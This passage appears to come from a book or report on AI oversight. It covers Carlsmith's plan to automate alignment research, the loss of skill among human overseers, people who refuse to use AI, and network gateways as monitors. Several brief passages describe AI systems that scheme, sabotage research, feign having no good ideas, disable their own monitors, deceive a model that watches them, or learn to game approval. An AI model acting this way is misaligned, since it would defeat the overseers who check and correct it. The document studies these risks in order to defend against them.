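| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Deciding whether a safety argument still holds for superintelligence |

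People have a good record of judging normal science, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that resembles it. He worries more about conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where he thinks people have made much less clear progress.

His plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to make the conceptual work easier to judge. AI researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on debate, on detecting deception, and on how models behave when nobody can check them. People could then judge conceptual research by examining the research itself, with help from AI critics, or by examining the system that produced it. If a model has been honest and careful on thousands of problems with known answers, and experiments show that models trained the same way stay honest on harder problems, people have some reason to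 trust its work where they can't check the answer.

Carlsmith also argues that people need only build an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which should be no harder than designing a safe superintelligence themselves. That system could then help them design one. People could keep watching its work and step in when they found a problem, without approving every stage.

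Yudkowsky and Wentworth's argument is most convincing against the assumption that a model that is honest on problems with known answers will also be honest on problems without them. A model may answer a thousand problems truthfully because it is honest, or because people could check those answers. Experiments such as sandwiching can help distinguish these explanations by withholding from the overseers answers that specialists know. But they can't directly test whether the model stays honest about systems too capable for any specialist to understand.

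But the argument goes too far if it means people can't judge any alignment research. Chen's team could measure how far its agents had reduced known faults, and METR's staff could reject the evaluations that models designed. These cases support Carlsmith's view that people can judge some of the work, but they are much weaker evidence about conceptual research. Chen's team also didn't check whether its improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

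Carlsmith takes some comfort that some of the work on making AI more capable is also hard to judge. This may slow that work too, and companies will have a commercial reason to solve the problem. He admits that the comfort is limited, because a mistaken belief that a superintelligence is safe may not show up in any measurement until it is too late to correct. A chip developer, by contrast, can measure a new chip's speed and try again if it fails.

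Scheming would make Carlsmith's plan much harder, because an AI system that wanted power could sabotage the research or pretend to have no good ideas. He hopes to prevent or detect scheming, and regards getting good research from a scheming system as a frightening last resort. He thinks there is a real chance of automating the research safely, but that it could plausibly fail, including for ordinary reasons such as too little time, data or staff.

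He also thinks that if alignment proves too hard even with AI help, AIs could still do research that produces evidence of the danger. If an AI reports that a model disables its own monitor in a certain situation, people can recreate the situation and check whether it does.

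## Does relying on AI weaken human overseers?

Recreating a fault that an AI reports takes skill, and people who let AI do most of their work may gradually lose that skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised the same worry about industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and a human operator had to watch for trouble and take over when it came.

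An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. These skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may handle the process like a beginner. He also takes over only when something has gone wrong, when the job is hardest. The more reliable the machine, the less practice he gets. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training.

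Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. People also learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later staff wouldn't have that experience. Software companies may now be in a similar position, since many of the engineers who review AI-written code learned to program without AI.

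An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to respond to a sudden alarm has no time for that. A reviewer who hasn't been following an agent has the same problem with every case.

Practice doesn't solve every problem Bainbridge described. If engineers automate a decision because a computer makes it faster and better than a person, a human supervisor can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it isn't clear how the supervisor would know whether the results were acceptable.

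### Bias, attention and skill

Relying on a machine can make someone a worse overseer in different ways, which need different remedies:

| Effect | When it appears | How to measure it | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | While the machine's advice is in front of her | Give her wrong advice and see whether she follows it | Have her decide before she sees the advice |
| Fading attention | After a long stretch in which little goes wrong | Plant faults late in a session | Breaks, and fewer but larger decisions |
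| Loss of skill | After weeks or months of letting the machine do the work | Take the machine away and test her | Regular practice without it |

Even skilled people can show automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI model's estimates. The AI made them more accurate overall, but they also abandoned initially correct assessments after wrong AI advice, at a rate of about 7 per cent. A time limit didn't make this more common, though it made the resulting errors larger. The more experienced experts relied less on the AI. Since nobody repeated the task without AI, some of the changed answers may be ordinary variation between two attempts.

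Researchers often measure how much people rely on advice like this:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40 per cent, sees an AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50, the AI's advice has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. This can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually improves accuracy, but it is a mistake when people give a bad estimate as much weight as a good one.

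People also reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an identification task in which members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. Training that only makes overseers more suspicious of AI could therefore lead them to dismiss real warnings.

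Both experiments measured whether people act on wrong advice. An overseer with an AI monitor also risks overlooking a problem because the monitor didn't flag it. That may be the more serious risk, since the monitor leaves nearly all records unflagged, but it is harder to study.

Overseers' attention can fade even when a machine gives them no advice. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to monitor the readings instead, and then asks who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

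Approval fatigue affects people who have to respond constantly, like the Claude Code testers who blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The effort of objecting matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. If a reviewer can approve with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse, she will probably approve more often than she should.

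### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that developers and the organisations that use agents are making human oversight worse. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while approving actions, following a long plan and foreseeing what could go wrong. Her tools show the agent's activity in a form that suits the agent. They argue that, over time, this work weakens the critical thinking and expertise it requires.

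This position paper argues from existing evidence and doesn't report a new experiment. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that such people would miss more of an agent's mistakes. Their most direct evidence about agents includes Dhanorkar's interviews with developers, which Passi helped conduct. Those interviews revealed risky shortcuts but didn't measure whether anyone's ability had declined.

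Much of the newer evidence also concerns people who used AI to do a task rather than people who checked its work. Checking can build skill, as it seems to have done for Google DeepMind's human fact-checkers. So the claim that oversight degrades the overseer is too broad, though it may well be true when oversight consists of approving one routine request after another.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that weak oversight could reinforce itself:

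1. A tired overseer approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim.
2. Developers treat her approvals as a sign of success and use them to train the agent.
3. The agent learns to write plans that get quick approval.
4. Overseers examine those plans less closely, so their approvals become even less informative.

In Wen's experiment, training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing, which makes part of this loop plausible. But Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a possibility and don't cite anyone who has measured it.

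One proposed remedy is for developers to design agents that support the overseer's judgement. For example, a bank's agent could ask the overseer to record her own decision on a loan before it shows its recommendation. It could also group related actions so that she can review them together, and stop before any step that is hard to reverse. At important moments, it could ask her what evidence would change her mind.

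Organisations that use AI agents should protect overseers' attention and skills. They can require breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and assign oversight to people who don't benefit from approving the work. They can also plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them, and have experts regularly do the underlying job without AI.

These measures have drawbacks, some of which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Tracking how long reviewers spend on each case is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge their staff. Reviewers who know that a program is timing them may simply leave the page open longer. Users may also dislike tools that make them think harder. Nobody has yet tested the measures together, so the evidence for them comes from separate studies of individual measures.

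Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They also accept that better explanations would help, but only if overseers read them, and explanations can be wrong.

### What happens when the AI is switched off

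The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, partly for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen, which they then switched on or off depending on the date.

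The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, then in about one patient in 17 doctors missed adenomas that they would previously have found.

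The later group of patients was slightly younger and included more men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other changes over those months could explain some of it. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

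Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) later looked for the same effect in a Norwegian trial and didn't find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, they followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

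| Doctors | Before AI | During the period of AI use | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4%, in examinations without AI | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7%, with AI | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5%, with AI | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, because Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using AI on other days. A doctor who is used to on-screen markers might search less actively on a day without them, but recover once the markers are permanently removed.

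Other explanations are possible. The AI didn't improve the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may not have relied on it much, which would make a loss of skill unlikely. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and some did few examinations in the last period. Together, the two studies are evidence that doctors who regularly use AI may do worse when they work without it, but not that the loss lasts.

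People may also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic trial in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, or even for the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test, or about 15 percentage points, and wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that overseers of coding agents particularly need. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more.

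Results within the AI group depended on how people used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
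| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who scored well may have been more interested or more able to begin with. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show how much either group would have known a month later. It also doesn't show whether programmers lose skills they already have.

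Other research points the same way but has similar limits. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it, though this experiment was also short. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that AI often improves immediate performance while leaving later unaided ability unchanged or lower, depending on how people use it. But it also says that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Companies have usage data on millions of people, but these data don't measure what people can do without AI. The experiments that do test this are short and involve few people.

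### Calculators, autopilots and drills

People have kept other skills after machines took over much of the work. Schools teach arithmetic to children who own calculators, and pilots practise emergencies in simulators although an autopilot does much of the flying. Bainbridge similarly recommended that operators of industrial plants take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical.

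She also saw that trainers can't simulate a fault nobody knows about, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies rather than fixed responses. This problem is bigger with AI because each new model may behave in ways that no drill has covered, while an airliner handles much the same for decades.

Losing some skills doesn't matter. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz, and they expect remembering exact syntax to become less important. An organisation has to work out which skills its checks depend on. A radiologist who audits an AI tool can safely forget how to arrange the department's rota by hand, but she still needs to know how to read a scan.

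It may also be possible to design AI help that teaches, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that some ways of using AI avoid harm. Most of the programmers who used AI to understand their code scored about the same as the group without AI. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but no significant improvement remained after the AI was removed.

Suppose overseers each spent half a day a week, a tenth of their working time, reviewing transcripts without AI, including some transcripts with planted faults. This would keep them in practice and give the organisation an independent check on what its AI monitor misses.

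The team would need many cases to notice a decline in skill, though. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 30 to 35 per cent. To detect a similar change in how often its members caught planted faults, the team would need each member to review about 35 such cases per period. A yearly test with ten cases would be far too small to detect it reliably.

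Someone also has to make sure that people really work without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the no-AI group used AI anyway. In another, about 25 per cent did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers solved this by switching to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. An employer could make similar checks only by watching its staff closely.

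Tests without AI can also help an organisation choose its overseers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. One explanation is that people who qualify for those contests use AI to add to their practice, while those who use it to avoid practice drop out. An employer who looked only at AI-assisted work might not be able to tell the two groups apart.

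These are reasons to avoid careless reliance on AI and to keep some people in practice without it, but they don't show that those people could do the whole job unaided. The Polish doctors had a complete skill to lose because they had examined patients without AI for years. Nobody has ever been able to read a billion agent decisions a month, and practice won't make that possible.

Practised overseers could still judge the cases an AI monitor flags, reread a sample of what it passed, and notice when its results stop making sense. If the monitor broke down, they couldn't do its reading themselves, so they would have to pause the agents. Bainbridge similarly advised that industrial plants should shut down automatically where stopping is simple and cheap, instead of waiting for an operator to work out what has gone wrong.

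## Why do some people refuse to use AI, and do their reasons hold?

Someone who wants to keep her skills can work without AI for half a day a week, but some people have stopped using it altogether or never started. Most object to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and few were thinking about oversight when they gave their reasons. Those reasons still matter for oversight, because if using AI is wrong or self-defeating, it could also be wrong or self-defeating for a company to use AI to monitor its agents.

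### Who refuses, and what they refuse

In *Why I don't use generative AI*, an academic programmer describes being in the minority at work and having no argument that would convince colleagues. The programmer gives personal reasons for refusing, arguing that using AI gives power to an industry that misuses it, that code from a language model has no intention behind it, and that users encourage other people to start. The programmer also fears that relying on AI would "rot my brain".

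Teachers and academics have refused in groups. *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025) has 1,467 signatures. The signatories pledge not to use generative AI to mark work or design courses, and not to train students to use it in place of their own effort. They oppose generative AI in education generally, but they ask schools only to respect their own right to refuse it. In *The Right to Resist*, Furze (2025) defends them against critics who read the letter as an attempt to ban AI.

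Other academics want their whole field to refuse. Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* criticises a letter from 419 researchers in 38 countries who consider generative AI "inappropriate in all phases" of reflexive qualitative analysis. Researchers who do this kind of analysis interpret material such as interviews while examining how their own views affect the result.

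Some people who fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity also avoid AI. They may avoid paying leading AI companies, use only models they can run on their own computers, or use AI without telling anyone, so as not to advertise it.

The boycott campaign QuitGPT is, by its own count, far larger than any of these groups. Young American activists started it in late January 2026, and about 17,000 people had signed up by 12 February. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Donald Trump. The activists objected to these donations and to US immigration enforcement's use of a tool that ran on an OpenAI model to screen job applicants.

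The campaign then grew quickly because of a dispute over military AI. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the US government to guarantee that it wouldn't use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the military. By early March, QuitGPT claimed that 2.5 million people had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott.

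These people are refusing quite different things:

| What they refuse | Example | What this would mean for AI-assisted oversight |
|---|---|---|
| One company's products | QuitGPT | Use another company's model |
| Using generative AI themselves | The programmer, the educators | Other people may use it |
| Any use of generative AI in their field | The qualitative researchers | Nobody should use it, if they thought the same about oversight |

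Only the view that nobody should use AI conflicts directly with the argument that overseeing AI requires AI. Someone who personally refuses to use AI can accept every premise of that argument and be glad that other people use AI for the monitoring.

### Does one subscription matter?

Many refusers don't want to strengthen AI companies. The programmer thinks that even free use does so, because companies track usage and treat it as evidence that people want their products. That evidence then persuades other businesses to buy AI. As an argument, this runs:

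1. AI companies are causing serious harm or danger.
2. People who use their products give them money or evidence of demand.
3. People shouldn't support those who cause serious harm if they can easily avoid it.

So people should stop using the products. One objection is that each person's support is tiny. A $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription brings in $240 a year. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reports that OpenAI was aiming to bring in about $30 billion in 2026, which is 125 million times as much.

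Even a large boycott would cost OpenAI little. If 10 million people left and 5 per cent of them were paying, as Alberto supposes, the company would lose 500,000 subscriptions, or $10 million a month. Over a year the loss would be $120 million, which is 0.4 per cent of $30 billion, slightly more than the 0.33 per cent Alberto gives.

The real number of cancellations is probably much lower. In Psst.org's *Raving Against the Machine*, QuitGPT's organisers say that four and a half million people have joined, but estimate that the campaign directly caused only about 200,000 cancellations. At $20 a month, the cancelled subscriptions would be worth $48 million a year. Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose wrongdoing, hasn't verified either figure. Some users would have left anyway. Alberto notes that ChatGPT's share of the US market for AI apps had fallen from 69.1 to 45.3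 per cent in the year before the campaign took off.

Supporters of the boycott reply that small refusals add up. The Guardian opinion piece *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the great boycotts succeeded because each person had to do something easy, such as buying a different coffee. Another programmer, in *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI*, answers the claim that one person makes no difference by comparing that person to a raindrop, which can't wear away a mountain alone.

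The reply is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. Suppose a company reconsiders a policy each time it loses 100,000 subscribers. One cancellation will almost certainly change nothing, but it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the company reconsider. On average, each cancellation has a hundred-thousandth of the effect of all 100,000. So cancelling isn't irrational, but a refuser should compare that small share with what she gives up.

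Someone who stops using a chatbot to plan holidays gives up very little, but a company that runs thousands of agents and switches off its AI monitor might miss an attack on a hospital. Not wanting to pay AI companies is therefore a fair reason to cancel a chatbot but a poor reason to do without a monitor. A government that doesn't want to pay an AI company for monitoring could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

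Institutions have more financial influence than individuals. QuitGPT's organisers say that one person at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures urging the university to cancel an AI contract worth over a million dollars a year. That is about what 4,000 individual subscriptions cost.

People can also refuse for a limited time. If a company needs four equally important generations of products to become secure, someone who pays only for the fourth withholds three-quarters of her support and still gets the best product.

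It is less clear whether people hurt a company when they stop using its free version. In *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant points out that OpenAI would save computing power if free users left, although investors might lose confidence in the company.

Refusal may work better as political pressure than as a way to reduce revenue. QuitGPT wants OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to political funds backed by big technology companies. It also wants OpenAI to ban the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The organisers can try to guide AI in this way without using it. They say that public pressure has an effect, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has admitted to staff that he handled the military deal badly. Admitting this doesn't amount to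 changing the policy, though, and the boycott continued.

The organisers have since moved further into politics. *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*, Bleeding the Future's campaign with more than 50 other groups, asks politicians to reject money from Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Brockman. The campaigners accuse the fund of trying to destroy AI regulation.

QuitGPT's organisers say they aren't against AI, so their boycott does little for someone who thinks all the leading companies are dangerous. Many people who left ChatGPT took their money to another AI company, Anthropic, whose Claude app rose to the top of Apple's App Store.

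### Using AI and sharing the blame

Some people would refuse to use AI even if they were sure that refusing would change nothing. A person who is offered a stolen bicycle should turn it down, even if the thief can find another buyer. In the same way, the educators object to AI products because companies built them with exploited workers and pirated books and art. They also object to AI's greenhouse gas emissions, and the consumer group Ethical Consumer adds that data centres need huge amounts of water for cooling.

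The programmer worries about influencing others. Honest users have to disclose that they used AI, but disclosure looks like a recommendation, and nobody can attach a full explanation of how to use AI carefully to every piece of work. So even a perfectly ethical user might lead someone else to pay a harmful company.

Few people apply such principles to everything they buy. The programmer admits to consuming chocolate, coffee and cod despite ethical doubts about them. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* takes the less absolute view that a product can be both useful and harmful, and that people have to ask whether the benefits outweigh the harm and for whom. Society gave up the pesticide DDT, for example, but kept long-haul flights.

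The complicity argument applies to some AI monitors more than others. A company that uses a large language model trained on pirated books as a monitor benefits from the piracy. But a researcher can also do AI-assisted oversight with a small classifier trained on her own organisation's transcripts, which involves no piracy and uses very little electricity. So people who object to how companies make generative AI can consistently accept some kinds of AI help.

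The argument also does not excuse a company that already runs AI agents from using AI to monitor them. The company already benefits from whatever wrongs went into making the agents, and running a monitor would add very little to those wrongs. Without a monitor, it may expose other people to harm it could have prevented. Only someone who generally avoids AI can plausibly refuse a monitor on grounds of conscience, and such a person rarely has thousands of agents to oversee.

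### Keeping an independent mind

People who refuse AI also want to protect their judgement from AI companies and their tools. In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, Guest, Suarez and colleagues compare universities' acceptance of AI with their earlier acceptance of the tobacco and oil industries' thinking. They want universities to counter the AI industry's marketing and protect expertise and critical thinking. A similar appeal by academics in the Netherlands, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), asks universities to reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies.

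Overseers have good reason to worry about financial independence. METR and Redwood Research relied on OpenAI's model and free computing credits when they investigated OpenAI's agents. Nothing suggests that this made them lenient, but an investigator who could work only with such help would depend on the company she was investigating.

The studies of doctors and programmers gave mixed evidence on whether AI weakens its users' own abilities. The programmer who fears "brainrot" hasn't seen it in colleagues who use AI fairly heavily, and thinks their experience and care may have protected them.

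People who don't use AI are useful to an organisation that does, because their mistakes are less likely to match a model's and the organisation can use their work to measure what people catch unaided. They may be hard to find, since some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI even when told not to.

But people can judge independently without giving up AI completely. For example, a reviewer can write down her decision before she sees the model's. Refusing to use AI at all may also leave her knowing less about how it goes wrong. The programmer concedes this about "brainrot": "I wouldn't know, seeing as I don't use LLMs."

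One of the programmer's reasons for refusing to use AI would also rule out overseeing AI without its help. When reading human code, the programmer tries to work out what its writer was thinking, and so doesn't want to read code that has no thinking behind it. Other people can decline to read AI-written code for that reason, but an overseer can't, because her job is to read what AI produces.

### The doomed climber

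Some philosophers have raised a different worry, which is that work on AI safety makes disaster worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a 2025 paper with the subtitle "A Climb to Armageddon?", imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. It will improve her grip, but it won't stop her from falling eventually, so anyone who gives it to her is helping her fall from higher up. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

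1. AI will at some point fail disastrously, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the power that AI can be expected to have at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

So they shouldn't take such measures. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle in which premises that look reasonable lead to a very implausible conclusion. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

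A lot depends on whether safety measures only postpone failure. Suppose a failure now would kill 100,000 people and one in ten years would kill 10 million. If safety measures have a probability *q* of preventing failure permanently, and otherwise delay it for ten years, the expected number of deaths with them is

(1 − q) × 10 million

This is lower than 100,000 only if *q* is above 99 per cent. The measures could be less reliable if the two disasters were closer in size. For example, if the later failure would kill only twice as many people, any *q* above 50 per cent would be enough.

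Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become reliable enough, because it always depends on fallible people and equipment. It also requires precision, while a powerful system can do damage almost at random. The hope that increasingly capable AI will help with safety is central to Carlsmith's strategy. Cappelen and colleagues argue that even if this help keeps pace on average with AI's power to do harm, it will sometimes fall behind, and the more powerful AI is when that happens, the worse the result.

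They also consider the objection that people should care about total harm, not just the first disaster. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and someone can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first disaster will then be larger. They reply that it is right because the later attacks will happen regardless. The choice is harder if the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself.

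Their most important concession for oversight is that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea. The climber will get higher with handles, but she can also grab one as she falls. An AI monitor that blocks an agent's harmful command is partly like a handle, because it limits the damage after something else has gone wrong. Anthropic's command classifier, for example, blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Such a monitor is also partly like chalk, because teams that relied on the classifier got more work out of their agents.

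But the argument fails as a reason to refuse AI help with oversight, because it applies equally to oversight without AI. A human inspector who prevents small disasters also lets people keep developing more powerful AI. If the premises are true, people should stop that development. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety* objects that the paper overlooks the many safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, who already want to halt AI development. The paper's conclusion does mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence.

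In another 2025 paper, Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein suggest that preventing small accidents might remove the warnings that would persuade the public to support a ban, and that it may be better to make political use of accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, reply that they doubt it is permissible to let serious harm become more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. Companies could also dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, while a huge one might come too late to learn from. An AI system that hides its intentions until it is powerful might give no warning.

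Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want people to make use of accidents that happen, not to cause or allow them. They also list using weaker AI systems to check stronger ones among the ways humanity might survive, so two of the three philosophers who devised the doomed climber think AI overseers might help.

### The case against abstinence

In January 2026 Cristopher Moore, who studies computer science and physics, and the biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu argued against refusal in Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*. They share many of the refusers' complaints and sympathise with "AI Luddites" who want workers to have a say in how technology affects them. But they argue that ignoring AI won't make it go away, and that people who ignore it will be easier to manipulate because they don't understand it.

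They compare refusing to use AI to abstinence-only sex education, which research has found ineffective or even counterproductive at reducing teenage pregnancy. They also compare it to the attempt to eliminate Covid-19 through strict lockdowns, which they say caused a backlash. In both cases, most people weren't willing to give up what they were asked to. Refusing AI could also widen inequality, since privileged students already use it to write applications and learn languages.

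The comparison with sex education is a good argument against expecting everyone to stop using AI. It is weaker against one person's refusal, since abstinence does prevent pregnancy in people who practise it. Refusing AI protects a person less, however, because her bank's AI agent can still turn down her loan and her data may still end up in a training set.

*Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* disputes that it is too late to stop AI, pointing out that society got rid of leaded petrol and asbestos despite fierce opposition from people who profited from them. But it calls refusing to use AI "righteous but ineffective" and favours making AI companies legally responsible for harm. These positions are consistent, because countries removed lead from petrol through regulation and did not rely on every driver refusing to buy it.

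Moore and Ogbunu want governments to employ experts who can test AI for accuracy and fairness and who don't depend on corporate profits. These experts have to run AI models but don't have to rely on them, just as a tobacco researcher can study cigarettes with a smoking machine without taking up smoking. Someone who refuses to use AI as an assistant can therefore still test it, but someone who refuses to run it at all has to leave the testing to others, even when the testing is done without AI's help.

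If only cautious people refuse, they may also lose influence to people who worry less. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers are especially concerned about safety, and AI doubles the output of everyone who uses it. If only those 100 refuse, their share of the company's work falls from 10 per cent to about 5. The company may then promote the more productive researchers and let them decide how to test its next model.

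This is a serious disadvantage for people inside AI companies, but influence doesn't always depend on output. A regulator has legal power even if she writes slowly, and QuitGPT gained attention because people refused together. Companies can also use the argument to justify racing to build dangerous AI, since each can say that a less careful rival would otherwise win.

### Can refusers demand control of AI?

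Someone who refuses to use AI but wants companies to control theirs may seem to want a result while rejecting the only means to it. If overseeing AI at its present scale requires using AI, she is asking others to do something she won't do herself.

Someone who refuses to use AI can consistently let others use it for oversight if she refuses because she wants to keep her skills or because AI isn't worth the money to her. Similarly, someone who doesn't drive can want good ambulance drivers. But if she thinks that using AI wrongs the artists whose work trained it, then by her reasoning, others wrong them too when they use it for oversight. To be consistent, she has to say that preventing a disaster justifies the wrong, accept only monitors that don't wrong artists, or demand that companies stop running agents they can't oversee without wronging artists.

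Refusing to use AI would work if everyone did it, because there would be no AI agents to oversee. The difficulty of overseeing AI without using it arises because most people haven't refused. A refuser is therefore consistent if she wants society to limit AI to what people can check, whether or not that is likely to happen.

In the meantime, refusers and users can divide the work. Some conscientious objectors have served in wars as medics, accepting the danger but refusing to fight. Refusers could similarly write rules, investigate complaints or provide unaided forecasts while others run the AI monitors. Sterri and Skjelbred discuss a less attractive division, in which some safety advocates speed up automation to provoke a backlash and others use the backlash to win a ban. They admit that this plan might be self-defeating if the public found out, whereas refusers and users can divide their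 work openly.

A refuser could even help to check the monitors. She could read a random sample of the transcripts that a monitor passed, which companies need somebody to do anyway. If she read the ones it flagged instead, a model would be choosing what she saw. Few of the passed transcripts would contain harmful actions, but she might notice a kind of mistake that the monitor makes repeatedly. The people running the monitor could then search for that mistake in all the transcripts she had no time to read.

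## Could AI be limited to what people can check?

Having people read a sample of the work an AI monitor has approved doesn't limit how much the agents produce. A company could instead change the agents' work so that people can check it. It could restrict what agents can access, accept some kinds of work only with evidence that a simple program can verify, or slow down until its staff understand what they are building. The argument that overseeing AI requires AI relies on the assumption that nobody will accept such limits. How plausible that is depends on what the limits achieve and what companies give up by adopting them.

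### Network logs and narrow permissions

A company can prevent an AI agent from damaging files and systems by blocking its access to them, which doesn't require a trained model. The company can route all of the agent's connections through a gateway, an ordinary program that blocks any destination not on a list of permitted ones and records every attempt. It can also give the agent its own account, with access only to the files its task requires.

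Simon Willison, a programmer who writes an influential technology blog, would rather rely on detailed records and ordinary tools than on AI monitors. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* reports that he worries an agent will try to deceive another model if it suspects that model is watching. An agent can't persuade a network gateway to let it through, because the gateway compares addresses and doesn't process explanations.

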